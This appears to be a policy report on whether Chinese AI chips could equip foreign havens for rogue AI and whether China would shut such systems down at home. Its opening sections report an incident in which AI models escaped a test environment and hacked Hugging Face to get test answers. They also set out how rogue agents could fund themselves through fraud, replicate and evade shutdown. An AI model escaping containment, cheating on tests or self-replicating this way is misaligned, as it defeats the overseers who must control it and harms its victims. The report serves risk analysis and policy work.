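# Chinese AI Chips as a Supply for Rogue AI Havens, and Whether China Would Act Against Rogue AI at Home

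## What a haven for rogue AI is and why chips matter

A rogue AI is an AI system that runs and acts outside the control of any developer, operator or state. It needs computers to run on, and those computers are located in some country. A haven is a jurisdiction whose government will not, or cannot, shut down rogue AI running on its territory. The government's motive doesn't matter, so a jurisdiction is a haven whether its government welcomes the system or doesn't know it is there.

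Large AI models are trained and run on accelerators, also called AI chips, which are processors specialized for the arithmetic involved. The American company Nvidia makes the best-known ones, and US export rules bar their sale to Russia, Iran and some other states that might refuse to help shut down a rogue AI. China makes its own accelerators, chiefly Huawei's Ascend line. Chinese chips could therefore equip a haven abroad, and China's data centers could host rogue AI at home.

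If criminals steal a model and run it, they are its operators, and the model becomes rogue only if they lose control of it or abandon it. People might also release a system on purpose. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe AI agents that a developer releases for profit or as an open-ended experiment, and that keep paying for their own upkeep after the developer loses interest. Defense planners have little experience with such systems. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) calls a powerful rogue AI a possible "novel class of threat actor", because existing doctrine deals with states and human groups. Sanctions and threats work on people with something to lose, and there may be no such person behind a rogue AI. A government that hosts one still has something to lose, which is a large part of why havens deserve attention.

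Chips from different makers can be compared in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is computing power equal, on paper, to that of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The research group Epoch AI measures this by peak 8-bit operations per second, the most low-precision arithmetic a chip can do (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). Huawei's Ascend 910C is equal to about three quarters of an H100, though Epoch had to assume the chip's 8-bit speed because there was no published figure. The unit leaves out memory, the links between chips, and software. Those omissions matter here because a chip producing text often spends its time waiting for data from memory.

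### How one loose model becomes a population

The argument for worrying about havens depends on a chain of events in which a model escapes, obtains computing power, earns money, uses the money to run more copies, and survives attempts to stop it.

Copying an AI model is the easy part of hosting it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models (the numbers that make up a trained model) at around one terabyte, which fits on a single disk. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI development, also says that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. So a country that couldn't build a leading model could still host copies of one.

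It is harder for an agent to earn enough to cover its costs. Qu and colleagues write this condition as E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period and C is everything it spends in that period: running the model, renting servers, paying for tools and transactions, and redoing failed work. They concede that there is little evidence that agents meet this condition. In one benchmark of real freelance projects, a leading agent completed 2.5 percent of the jobs. However, one developer reported an agent that made about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and the maker of another system reports running costs of about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. These figures come from different systems, so they don't establish whether either one is profitable, but they suggest that agents are not wildly far from breaking even.

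The freelance result is also becoming outdated. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that agents in early 2026 could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided the results were easy to check. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the same agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary, which are skills a fugitive AI would need. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that North Korea has stolen billions through cyber intrusions and cryptocurrency theft, and suggests that a rogue AI could also fund itself this way while spreading copies across scattered data centers.

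According to Qu and colleagues, a population of AI agents persists when it brings new copies online faster than others shut copies down. As an invented example, 1,000 copies that can pay for 50 new ones a week but lose 100 a week to cloud companies and police would be gone in 20 weeks. In a haven, where nobody shuts copies down, the same 50 new copies a week would double the population in that time.

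But they double it only if there are chips to run on. A friendly government lowers the rate of shutdowns, but the supply of chips within reach limits how many copies can run. Extending the race to havens is an inference, since Qu and colleagues write about agents that move between jurisdictions, not about states that shelter them.

### METR's analysis of rogue replication

The argument in this form goes back to METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes published in November 2024. They looked for a barrier at each step that would decisively stop rogue agents. They estimated that agents with 5 percent of the market in business email compromise, a fraud that tricks companies into paying the wrong account, would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They assumed that agents would pay for computing power much as anyone else does, and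 that sellers' identity checks would not reliably stop them. They expected the agents to survive by spreading across many small clusters.

METR's threshold for a large rogue population was about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 13,000 Ascend 910Cs. That is under 2 percent of the computing power that You et al. attribute to Huawei's 2025 output. The threshold is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Barnett argues more generally that nobody knows how far hardware can spread before it has spread too far, and that governments might discover the limit only after crossing it.

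Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier, but they disagreed about how much the threat mattered, and METR gave it lower priority than other dangers in its later work. Any estimate of how many chips would be too many depends heavily on the 10,000 figure from their analysis.

Their scenario also does not require a haven. Its agents hide in ordinary countries whose police would shut them down if they could. In a haven, agents would not need to hide. Copies could run together in one large data center, with steady power and fast links between chips, instead of in small hidden clusters. This is a convenience for an AI that already hides well, but it could determine whether an AI that hides badly survives, and METR found that the agents of early 2026 were bad at hiding.

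### What changed in 2026

In 2024 the idea of AI agents going rogue was mostly hypothetical. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made these deployments highly robust, but METR expected that robustness to grow substantially within months. METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

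METR judged that the agents could not withstand a high-priority effort to shut them down by the company that owns the machines. That finding is less reassuring for a haven, where whoever controls the machines makes no such effort.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers, without anyone having told them to. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. During a test of hacking ability, a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity.

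These models were not rogue AI of the kind METR described in 2024. They pursued a narrow goal, OpenAI's account mentions no attempt to earn money or set up copies elsewhere, and OpenAI was able to deactivate the unreleased model. But the incident shows how long it can take to work out whose AI is responsible. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took a week or more after the first sign of trouble to discover that the hackers were its own models, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Hugging Face had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), but it had only a suspicion. Conditions were also favorable, since both companies cooperated and the owner could switch the models off. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that once an agent has left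 its original machines and begun to replicate, no single off switch remains.

### Deliberate, negligent and unwitting havens

There is no public case of a state sheltering a rogue AI, but havens could come about in three ways, and each calls for a different response.

In a deliberate haven, the government knowingly protects a rogue AI, perhaps for a share of its income or because it damages rivals. Other states would put pressure on the haven. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic measures or the threat of force might manage a small number of states that refuse to let others track their AI hardware, but that enough untracked hardware in such states could make tracking infeasible. Deliberate havens may stay rare because the arrangement is somewhat unstable. The government either gains control of the AI, which makes it a state weapon and no longer a rogue AI, or lives with an uncontrolled AI with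 hacking abilities inside its own networks.

A country can become a negligent haven through indifference alone. Its government knows about the rogue AI, or could easily find out, but does nothing because no law applies, the request for help comes from a country it dislikes, or the damage falls on foreigners. A modest incentive might persuade such a government to act.

An unwitting haven is a country that would shut down a rogue AI but cannot find it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes an optimistic case in which a rogue AI has reached only a few data centers that authorities can easily locate. It warns that in other cases, tracking the AI down could be very difficult or effectively impossible. Smuggled chips make the search harder because they may leave no sales or customs records. Threats are useless against an unwitting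 haven, which needs technical help and information instead. Any country with many accelerators could become one, including the United States.

The three can be hard to tell apart from outside, because a government hiding a rogue AI and one that has failed to find it will both report that there is none. Mistaking either for the other is harmful, and the drastic alternatives to cooperation are poor. Barnett cites a RAND study of measures such as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, and thinks even these might not work.

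### China as supplier and China as host

Two questions about China are easy to confuse. The first is whether Chinese chips will end up in havens elsewhere, which depends on how many chips China can make, who in China wants them, what risks its companies will take and how well Beijing polices its exports. The second is whether China could itself be a haven, which depends on what Chinese authorities can detect on their own territory, how quickly they would act and whom they would tell.

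Whether China supplies havens and whether it becomes one are separate questions. China might crush rogue AI at home while its traders sell accelerators to a government that shelters it. Or it might export almost no chips and still have copies running unnoticed in a provincial data center. Of the three ways to become a haven, the unwitting one is the most plausible for China, because a state that prizes control has little reason to leave an uncontrolled system alone once it knows about it. This judgment is based on incentives rather than any recorded case.

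Officials in a crisis would face both questions at once, and would have to decide what to do about China before they knew the answers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that the research organization RAND ran with current and former US officials and policy analysts. The participants played the president's senior security advisers after a simulated cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first they did not know who was behind it. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that called for an assertive military response. They saw no way to combine that with the rapid cooperation with China that they thought would be needed to lock down networks and stop the spread if a rogue AI was responsible.

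Few writers discuss chip supply and China's conduct at home together, but there are two main views on each. On supply, one view is that China has no chips to spare, given that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent of Nvidia's computing output in 2026. The other is that Chinese chips will reach sanctioned states anyway, because a dangerous quantity is a small fraction of even that output. On China's conduct at home, optimists expect Beijing to shut down rogue AI and work with other governments, and they can point to its September 2026 agreement with Washington to set up a line for AI incidents. Skeptics expect Beijing to act late, alone or in secret.

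## The view that China has no chips to spare

If Chinese companies cannot get enough Ascends for themselves, Huawei has little reason to sell any to a haven. The best evidence that China is short of chips comes from research on a different question, whether Huawei can catch up with Nvidia. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that Huawei can't catch up and that Washington should keep its export controls. A 2026 Epoch AI study of Huawei's roadmap reaches a similar conclusion. The study models how many chips Huawei can build and what stops it from building more.

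In the council's middle scenario, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027. Even when the council doubled all three numbers, it found that Huawei would produce only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. The council also argues that China's demand for computing power is growing exponentially while its production grows linearly, so the shortage should get worse.

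Neither study is about havens. Whether China could spare 20,000 chips depends on how many chips Huawei makes, what limits that number, and who is waiting for them. Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's matters for the competition between the two companies, but we can't tell from it whether China has chips to spare.

### How Huawei and its suppliers make an Ascend

Huawei's Ascend AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. The logic dies do the arithmetic, and the memory beside them holds the model and its data. Powerful AI chips mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. Thousands of tiny wires connect each stack to the logic dies through an interposer, a slab of silicon beneath both. Huawei designs the Ascend but relies on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, for logic dies and increasingly on CXMT, China's leading memory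 maker, for memory. Packaging firms assemble the parts.

US export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors per square millimeter as the process Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Huawei can make up for this with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the share of working dies is roughly e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the die's area.

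Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of the 137-square-millimeter dies for a Huawei phone chip work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies would work at the same defect density. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and on the same assumptions about 18 percent of those dies would work. The newer Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, of which about 35 percent would work. The 70 percent is an assumption, not a measurement of SMIC's yield, but the example shows why Huawei might accept smaller dies even though they made the 950 weaker on paper than the 910C.

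Huawei could use large dies in the 910C partly because SMIC didn't have to make all of them. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a 2025 report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up this supply by mid-2026.

Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to make, from the start of work on the wafer to the finished package. TSMC needs about three months for similar chips. So if a foreign government ordered Ascends in January, Huawei could deliver newly made ones around September. To deliver sooner, it would have to divert chips meant for customers who ordered earlier.

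Whether SMIC still limits the total is less clear. Patel and colleagues forecast that by the end of 2025 SMIC would have more than enough capacity for Ascend dies, while Tom's Hardware describes Chinese factories as barely keeping up. Epoch AI assumes that memory is the tighter limit through 2028. If logic dies or packaging run short first, its estimates of what China can make from domestic parts are too high.

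### Why memory is the tightest limit

The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024. The three companies that dominate the market, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, can no longer legally sell China the kinds that Huawei wants. CXMT makes a lot of ordinary memory but has made very little HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that at the end of 2025 it devoted about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to HBM, and they expect that number to reach about 30,000 by the end of 2026.

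One reason is that HBM is difficult to make. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35 percent of CXMT's memory dies for HBM3, a recent generation, are usable and that 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25 percent. Stacks can crack, warp or overheat, and taller ones are even harder to make.

The other reason is that CXMT earns less from making HBM for Huawei than it would from making ordinary memory. Ordinary memory is in short supply worldwide, and CXMT's operating margin on it reached about 70 percent in early 2026. A wafer of ordinary memory also holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. CXMT's prospectus for a stock market listing doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect the government to push CXMT to make it, because China's AI industry needs it.

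Huawei relied on stockpiled HBM in 2025. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month between when the American controls were announced and when they took effect. China accumulated about 13 million stacks from all sources, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

Epoch AI estimated how much of this stockpile was left at the start of 2026. It assumed that Huawei received 80 percent of the stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes each. Huawei then built roughly 300,000 older 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which used about 122 million gigabytes if a fifth of the packages failed in assembly. The remaining 45 million or so would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI added another 150,000, on the theory that smuggled memory had made the stockpile last longer in 2025, and assumed that Huawei would use all the remaining memory in 2026.

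### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Together with the other kinds of memory, this gives about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The chip counts in the table are from Epoch AI. The last column divides Epoch's total of 880,000 H100-equivalents among the chips, counting each 950 as about half an H100 and each 910C as a little over three quarters of one.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents, roughly |
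|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Cheaper memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or saved by smuggling | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

By the same method, Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. That is about four times as many chips as Huawei, and Nvidia's are much faster on average. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei, its chips provide only 6 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's.

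The 910Cs provide almost 40 percent of the estimated computing power for the year, but they depend on a stockpile of memory that is running out. From 2027 Huawei will need another source of memory to maintain its output. With only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026.

The total of 1.5 million is better supported than the breakdown. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own expectations, but Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggling, which is based on unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, highly speculative. The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is also open to doubt. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Either Huawei is making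 fewer 950DTs than Epoch AI thinks, or more of them contain foreign memory.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a report by The Information that Huawei had told some customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves. The report describes a smuggling route in which packaging firms outside mainland China attach HBM to nearly useless processors, because US rules classify such a package by its processor. Couriers carry the packages over the border from Hong Kong, and workshops melt the solder to recover the memory. The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, so it doesn't show how many Ascends this route supports.

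Earlier forecasts call for caution about all of these numbers. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce asserted that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast 805,000 Ascends, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, so the official figure was too low by a factor of about four. Patel and colleagues then made a low forecast of their own for 2026. They thought CXMT could supply enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips without more foreign HBM. They had considered cheaper memory as an alternative but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models.

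### Who wants the chips in China

Chinese companies have already ordered much of this output. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, because of orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Demand jumped after the April release of DeepSeek's V4, an AI model adapted to Huawei's chips.

The Chinese government adds to the demand. According to Tom's Hardware, it has told domestic technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, and it is pushing for domestic suppliers to cover up to 80 percent of the market at home. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, although small shipments of its H200 chip have since begun. This policy keeps Ascends in China because Chinese companies have few alternatives to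 them at home and can use Nvidia chips in their foreign data centers.

DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei also competes for Chinese HBM with other AI chip designers, such as Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's output to fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028.

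Prices are consistent with a shortage. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, for a 950DT card in September, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier. The Straits Times puts the increase at 60 percent. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000. Memory costs explain some of the high price. A broker told The Information that one unit of HBM3E, a newer generation of memory, now sells for about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year ago. A 950DT has four stacks, so at that price the memory alone would cost about $16,000.

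The revenue figure is hard to reconcile with the number of chips. If Huawei sold 1.5 million Ascends for $12 billion, it would earn an average of only $8,000 per chip. This may be because the revenue projection came before the late-summer price increases and many of the 950DTs will ship at the end of the year or later. Epoch AI's count may also be too high, in which case the shortage is worse than its model implies.

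Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, acknowledged that the company lacks the capacity to meet demand even in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian account of a story in The Register. Xu said Chinese customers come first and Huawei isn't planning to expand abroad for now. His statements are probably the best single piece of evidence for the view that China has no chips to spare. But he also said Huawei supplies a limited number of customers abroad.

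### Half of the chips need no HBM

The largest entry in Epoch AI's estimate, the 750,000 950PRs, avoids the HBM limit. Huawei has not said exactly what memory the 950PR uses, but Epoch AI infers that it is close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind of memory that is similar to what phones use and that CXMT makes in large quantities. Epoch AI bases this on the memory's speed and on a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

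The two versions of the 950 have the same logic dies but different memory. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes, which it can access at 1.6 terabytes a second, while the full version of the 950DT has 144 gigabytes at 4 terabytes a second. Epoch AI expects the 950DTs of 2026 to have only 96 gigabytes, because CXMT probably can't make the taller memory stacks in quantity. The difference in speed matters because a language model works in two stages. In prefill it processes the whole input at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory. In decode it generates its answer piece by piece and has to fetch the model's weights from memory repeatedly. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at decode.

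A 950PR can still do decode, but more slowly, and buyers don't seem to consider it second-rate. Tom's Hardware calls it the main chip that China's largest technology companies are trying to buy, and reports that its price has risen by about 20 percent. Tom's Hardware also places the 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200 in performance, whereas Epoch AI rates it at half an H100. The ratings may differ because of numerical precision. The 950PR can do about as many 4-bit operations per second as an H100 can do 8-bit operations, but half as many when both use 8 bits.

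A shortage of HBM need not mean a shortage of Ascends, because Huawei could make more chips like the 950PR. Epoch AI sees no sign of this in Huawei's roadmap through 2029. If it did, production would be limited by the supply of SMIC's logic dies or of LPDDR, which CXMT can also sell to other customers at high prices.

### How long the scarcity could last

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make around 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 if its only HBM came from CXMT and its smaller Chinese competitor XMC. That would be about eight times what Chinese HBM supports in 2026, but only slightly more than Huawei's total for 2026 from all sources. Huawei would need about two years to replace the HBM stockpile it is now using up. The estimate leaves out smuggling and chips with cheaper memory, so actual production could be considerably higher.

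Epoch AI also considered an optimistic scenario in which Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month and devote 30 percent of them to HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about 14 to 20 times its 2026 output. Epoch AI describes this calculation as rough, and it depends on guesses about a chip whose specifications Huawei hasn't published. Even that output would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

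Recent announcements suggest that Huawei is in a hurry. The roadmap that the Council on Foreign Relations examined in 2025 scheduled the Ascend 960 for the last quarter of 2027. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the 960DT will now arrive in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. In November 2026 Huawei also said that it would disclose an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the chips that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). Neither announcement by itself increases Huawei's supply of memory. If The Information is right about the 960DT, the new chip will at first make Huawei more dependent on smugglers.

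More production wouldn't necessarily end the shortage, since Chinese demand may grow just as fast. The council's argument about exponential demand could still hold in 2030 even if Huawei were making ten times as many chips. But the number of chips that a rogue AI population needs doesn't rise with Chinese demand. As production grows, that number becomes a smaller share of China's supply, even if Chinese companies still can't get enough chips.

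### Large exports and small ones

METR's threshold for a large rogue population, 10,000 H100-equivalents, is about 20,000 Ascend 950s. Huawei produces that much computing power in about four days at its average rate for 2026. DeepSeek wants eight times that many chips for a single data center. If Huawei diverted 20,000 chips, DeepSeek might wait a little longer for part of its order, and the rest of the Chinese AI industry would hardly be affected.

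Beijing seems unlikely to allow exports on the scale of Nvidia's. If Huawei sent 500,000 chips abroad in 2026, it would give up a third of its production while Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were waiting for chips and the government was telling them to buy Chinese. The shortage is good evidence against large exports of Ascend chips in the next year or two, which is roughly the claim the Council on Foreign Relations and Epoch AI set out to test.

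Nvidia's experience shows that a shortage does little to stop small flows of chips. The council notes that Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand, and US law restricts what the company may sell to China. Smugglers still bring its most advanced chips into China, though The Straits Times describes the quantities as modest. Even quantities that are modest for the Chinese AI industry could be large for a haven.

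A shortage does discourage sellers who only want money. A trader who can get $37,000 for a 950DT in Shenzhen, with no legal risk, will send it to a sanctioned country only for much more. But if Beijing wanted to help a partner government for political reasons, it could tell Huawei to move that government up the queue. Huawei would lose little by complying, because the partner would pay about the same price as buyers in China. No source documents Beijing giving such an instruction for a state that might shelter rogue AI. Xu's remark about foreign customers shows only that Huawei makes exceptions to its rule of serving China first.

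The shortage also depends partly on Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips, which it could lift. The council estimated that 3 million imported H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make itself in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. If Beijing let Chinese companies buy Nvidia chips freely, and Washington kept approving the sales, those companies would need fewer Ascends, and Huawei would have more to sell elsewhere. The council supports export controls because they keep China short of computing power, and that shortage may also keep Ascends in China.

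Used chips could also become a source of supply. Huawei shipped about 1.3 million Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025, by Patel and colleagues' count. Their owners have good reason to keep them running while new chips are scarce. But once the Ascend 960 and its successors are available in quantity, data centers will start to replace their 910Bs and 910Cs, and a buyer whom Nvidia can't legally supply may want the old ones.

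## The view that Chinese chips will reach sanctioned states

In August 2026, while Chinese companies were waiting for Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei offered 2,008 AI chips to the Egyptian government. Huawei makes that many in about half a day, based on Epoch AI's estimate for the year. People who expect Chinese chips to reach sanctioned states think offers like this matter more than the shortage at home. A small export takes very little of Huawei's output, and both Huawei and Beijing have reasons to want one.

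Huawei wants customers abroad before it has many chips to sell them. If a government builds its first AI data center around Ascend chips and its engineers learn Huawei's software, it will probably buy Ascends again. Beijing could gain influence over governments that Washington refuses to supply. Huawei could supply older models, which it and its Chinese customers will need less as newer ones arrive.

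On this view, a sanctioned government is close to an ideal customer for Chinese chips. It can't legally buy Nvidia's, so it may accept slower ones, and the United States won't make it a better offer.

### Who makes the argument

Allen Maggard, an analyst at the Washington security nonprofit C4ADS, comes closest to making the whole argument. In Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions*, Maggard argues that economic restrictions are pushing Russia toward Chinese computing hardware and that Moscow probably intends to build a "parallel technology bloc" with Beijing. Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, has said it hopes to run its AI model on Chinese processors. C4ADS has no obvious commercial stake, but Maggard mostly explains what Moscow wants rather than what Beijing will supply.

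In 2025, US officials cited Huawei's offers in a debate about exports of American chips. A July 2025 Bloomberg story republished by Advisor Perspectives describes two camps in the Trump administration. One wanted to quickly approve the large Nvidia and AMD deals that Trump had promoted in the Persian Gulf, before Huawei could lock in customers and ship them larger volumes later. The other thought Washington could take its time and demand stricter security conditions, because Huawei was offering only a few thousand chips, and not its best ones. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress not to take much comfort in China's low production, "because we know they have global ambitions".

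David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used a Malaysian announcement about Huawei's Ascend chips to justify repealing the Biden-era AI diffusion rule, which limited many countries' access to American AI chips. Lim (2025), in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*, reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang praised the administration for wanting to change the rules now that foreign companies were serious competitors. Huang called US export controls a failure.

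These people had reason to make a few thousand chips sound important, though they could still be right about Huawei. Huawei's offers helped Sacks defend the administration's policy. Nvidia expected tighter controls to cost it $5.5 billion in a single quarter, and the offers helped it argue for fewer restrictions on its own sales. Kessler's warning supported the work of the agency that enforces the controls. The officials who wanted to wait may have been too relaxed, since the administration had greatly underestimated Huawei's production.

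The officials were mainly worried about losing customers such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Malaysia to Huawei. Applying their argument to Russia or Iran means inferring how Huawei would act there from how it treats buyers who have other options.

### Offers, talks and deliveries

No delivery of an Ascend chip to a buyer outside China has been confirmed. By the time it made its offer to Egypt, Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell the chips abroad without completing a deal, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). The table lists its known attempts and plans.

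| Date | Place | Chips | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | UAE | 910Bs, low thousands | Parties there showed no interest |
| 2025 | Saudi Arabia | 910Bs, low thousands | Talks, which one source called advanced |
| 2025 | Thailand | 910Bs, low thousands | Unclear |
| 2025 | Malaysia, private project | About 3,000 Ascends | Huawei said it had shipped none |
| June 2026 | Latin America | 950s for Huawei's own cloud | Under study, no timeline |
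| July 2026 | South Korea | AI chips, number unknown | Launch planned for late 2026 |
| August 2026 | Egypt | 2,008 chips, mostly 950s | Egypt announced a separate Nvidia-based project |
| September 2026 | Malaysia, state project | 910Cs, number unknown | Under evaluation, nothing signed |

Bloomberg reported the 2025 offers after interviewing about half a dozen anonymous people. *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026) also reports the South Korean plan second-hand. The head of Huawei's cloud business in Latin America confirmed the plan for that region on the record in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026), but added that the 950 was still "in the early stages" of deployment in China.

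Malaysia shows that an announced deployment doesn't mean chips have shipped. In May 2025 a deputy minister said that a national AI program would run on Ascends, which would have made Malaysia the first country outside China to deploy them. Sacks shared reports of the speech the next day, citing the deal as a reason to change American policy. The deputy minister's office then retracted the remarks, and Huawei told Lim that it had sold no Ascends in Malaysia and that the government had bought none.

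The idea came back in September 2026, when Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported that the government was leaning toward Huawei for a project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million). The state-linked company Telekom Malaysia manages the project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. Huawei was quoting Chinese buyers $37,000 for a 950DT that month. At that price, the whole budget would buy about 13,000 cards, with nothing left for buildings or power. This is only a rough guide to the size of the order, because Malaysia was considering the older 910C.

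If Malaysia goes ahead, it will be the first foreign government known to have chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones. The Star's *US to impose new export licence requirements on advanced chips to Malaysia* (2026) reports that Washington decided in November to require licenses for advanced chips shipped to Malaysia and four other countries, to stop traders from diverting them. The requirement could push Malaysia toward Huawei by making Nvidia chips harder to get, or away from it, because Washington can now offer licenses in return for turning Huawei down.

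Huawei made a formal bid to build data centers in Egypt for military, surveillance and other government uses, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *"هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك* (2026). It proposed 1,408 chips from the Ascend 950 series for training AI models and another 600 chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, for running them, and said it could build everything in 12 months. If all the chips were 950s, the order would come to about 1,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of METR's threshold for a large rogue population.

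The US State Department began putting together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. President Xi Jinping visited Cairo at the start of September, and the two governments agreed to expand cooperation on AI. Soon after Xi left, Egypt announced a $1 billion data center built on Nvidia technology (Lee, 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). Egypt could still accept Huawei's bid for the government data centers, but Huawei's most advanced offer so far had led to a large American deal within weeks.

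Huawei is also marketing much larger systems abroad. In March 2026 it showed its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a group of linked chips that works as one machine, at a trade fair in Barcelona. TrendForce's *Huawei to Show Atlas 950 SuperPoD Overseas for First Time* puts its size at 8,192 950DT chips, or about 4,000 H100-equivalents. Three of these systems would exceed METR's threshold. No foreign orders are known.

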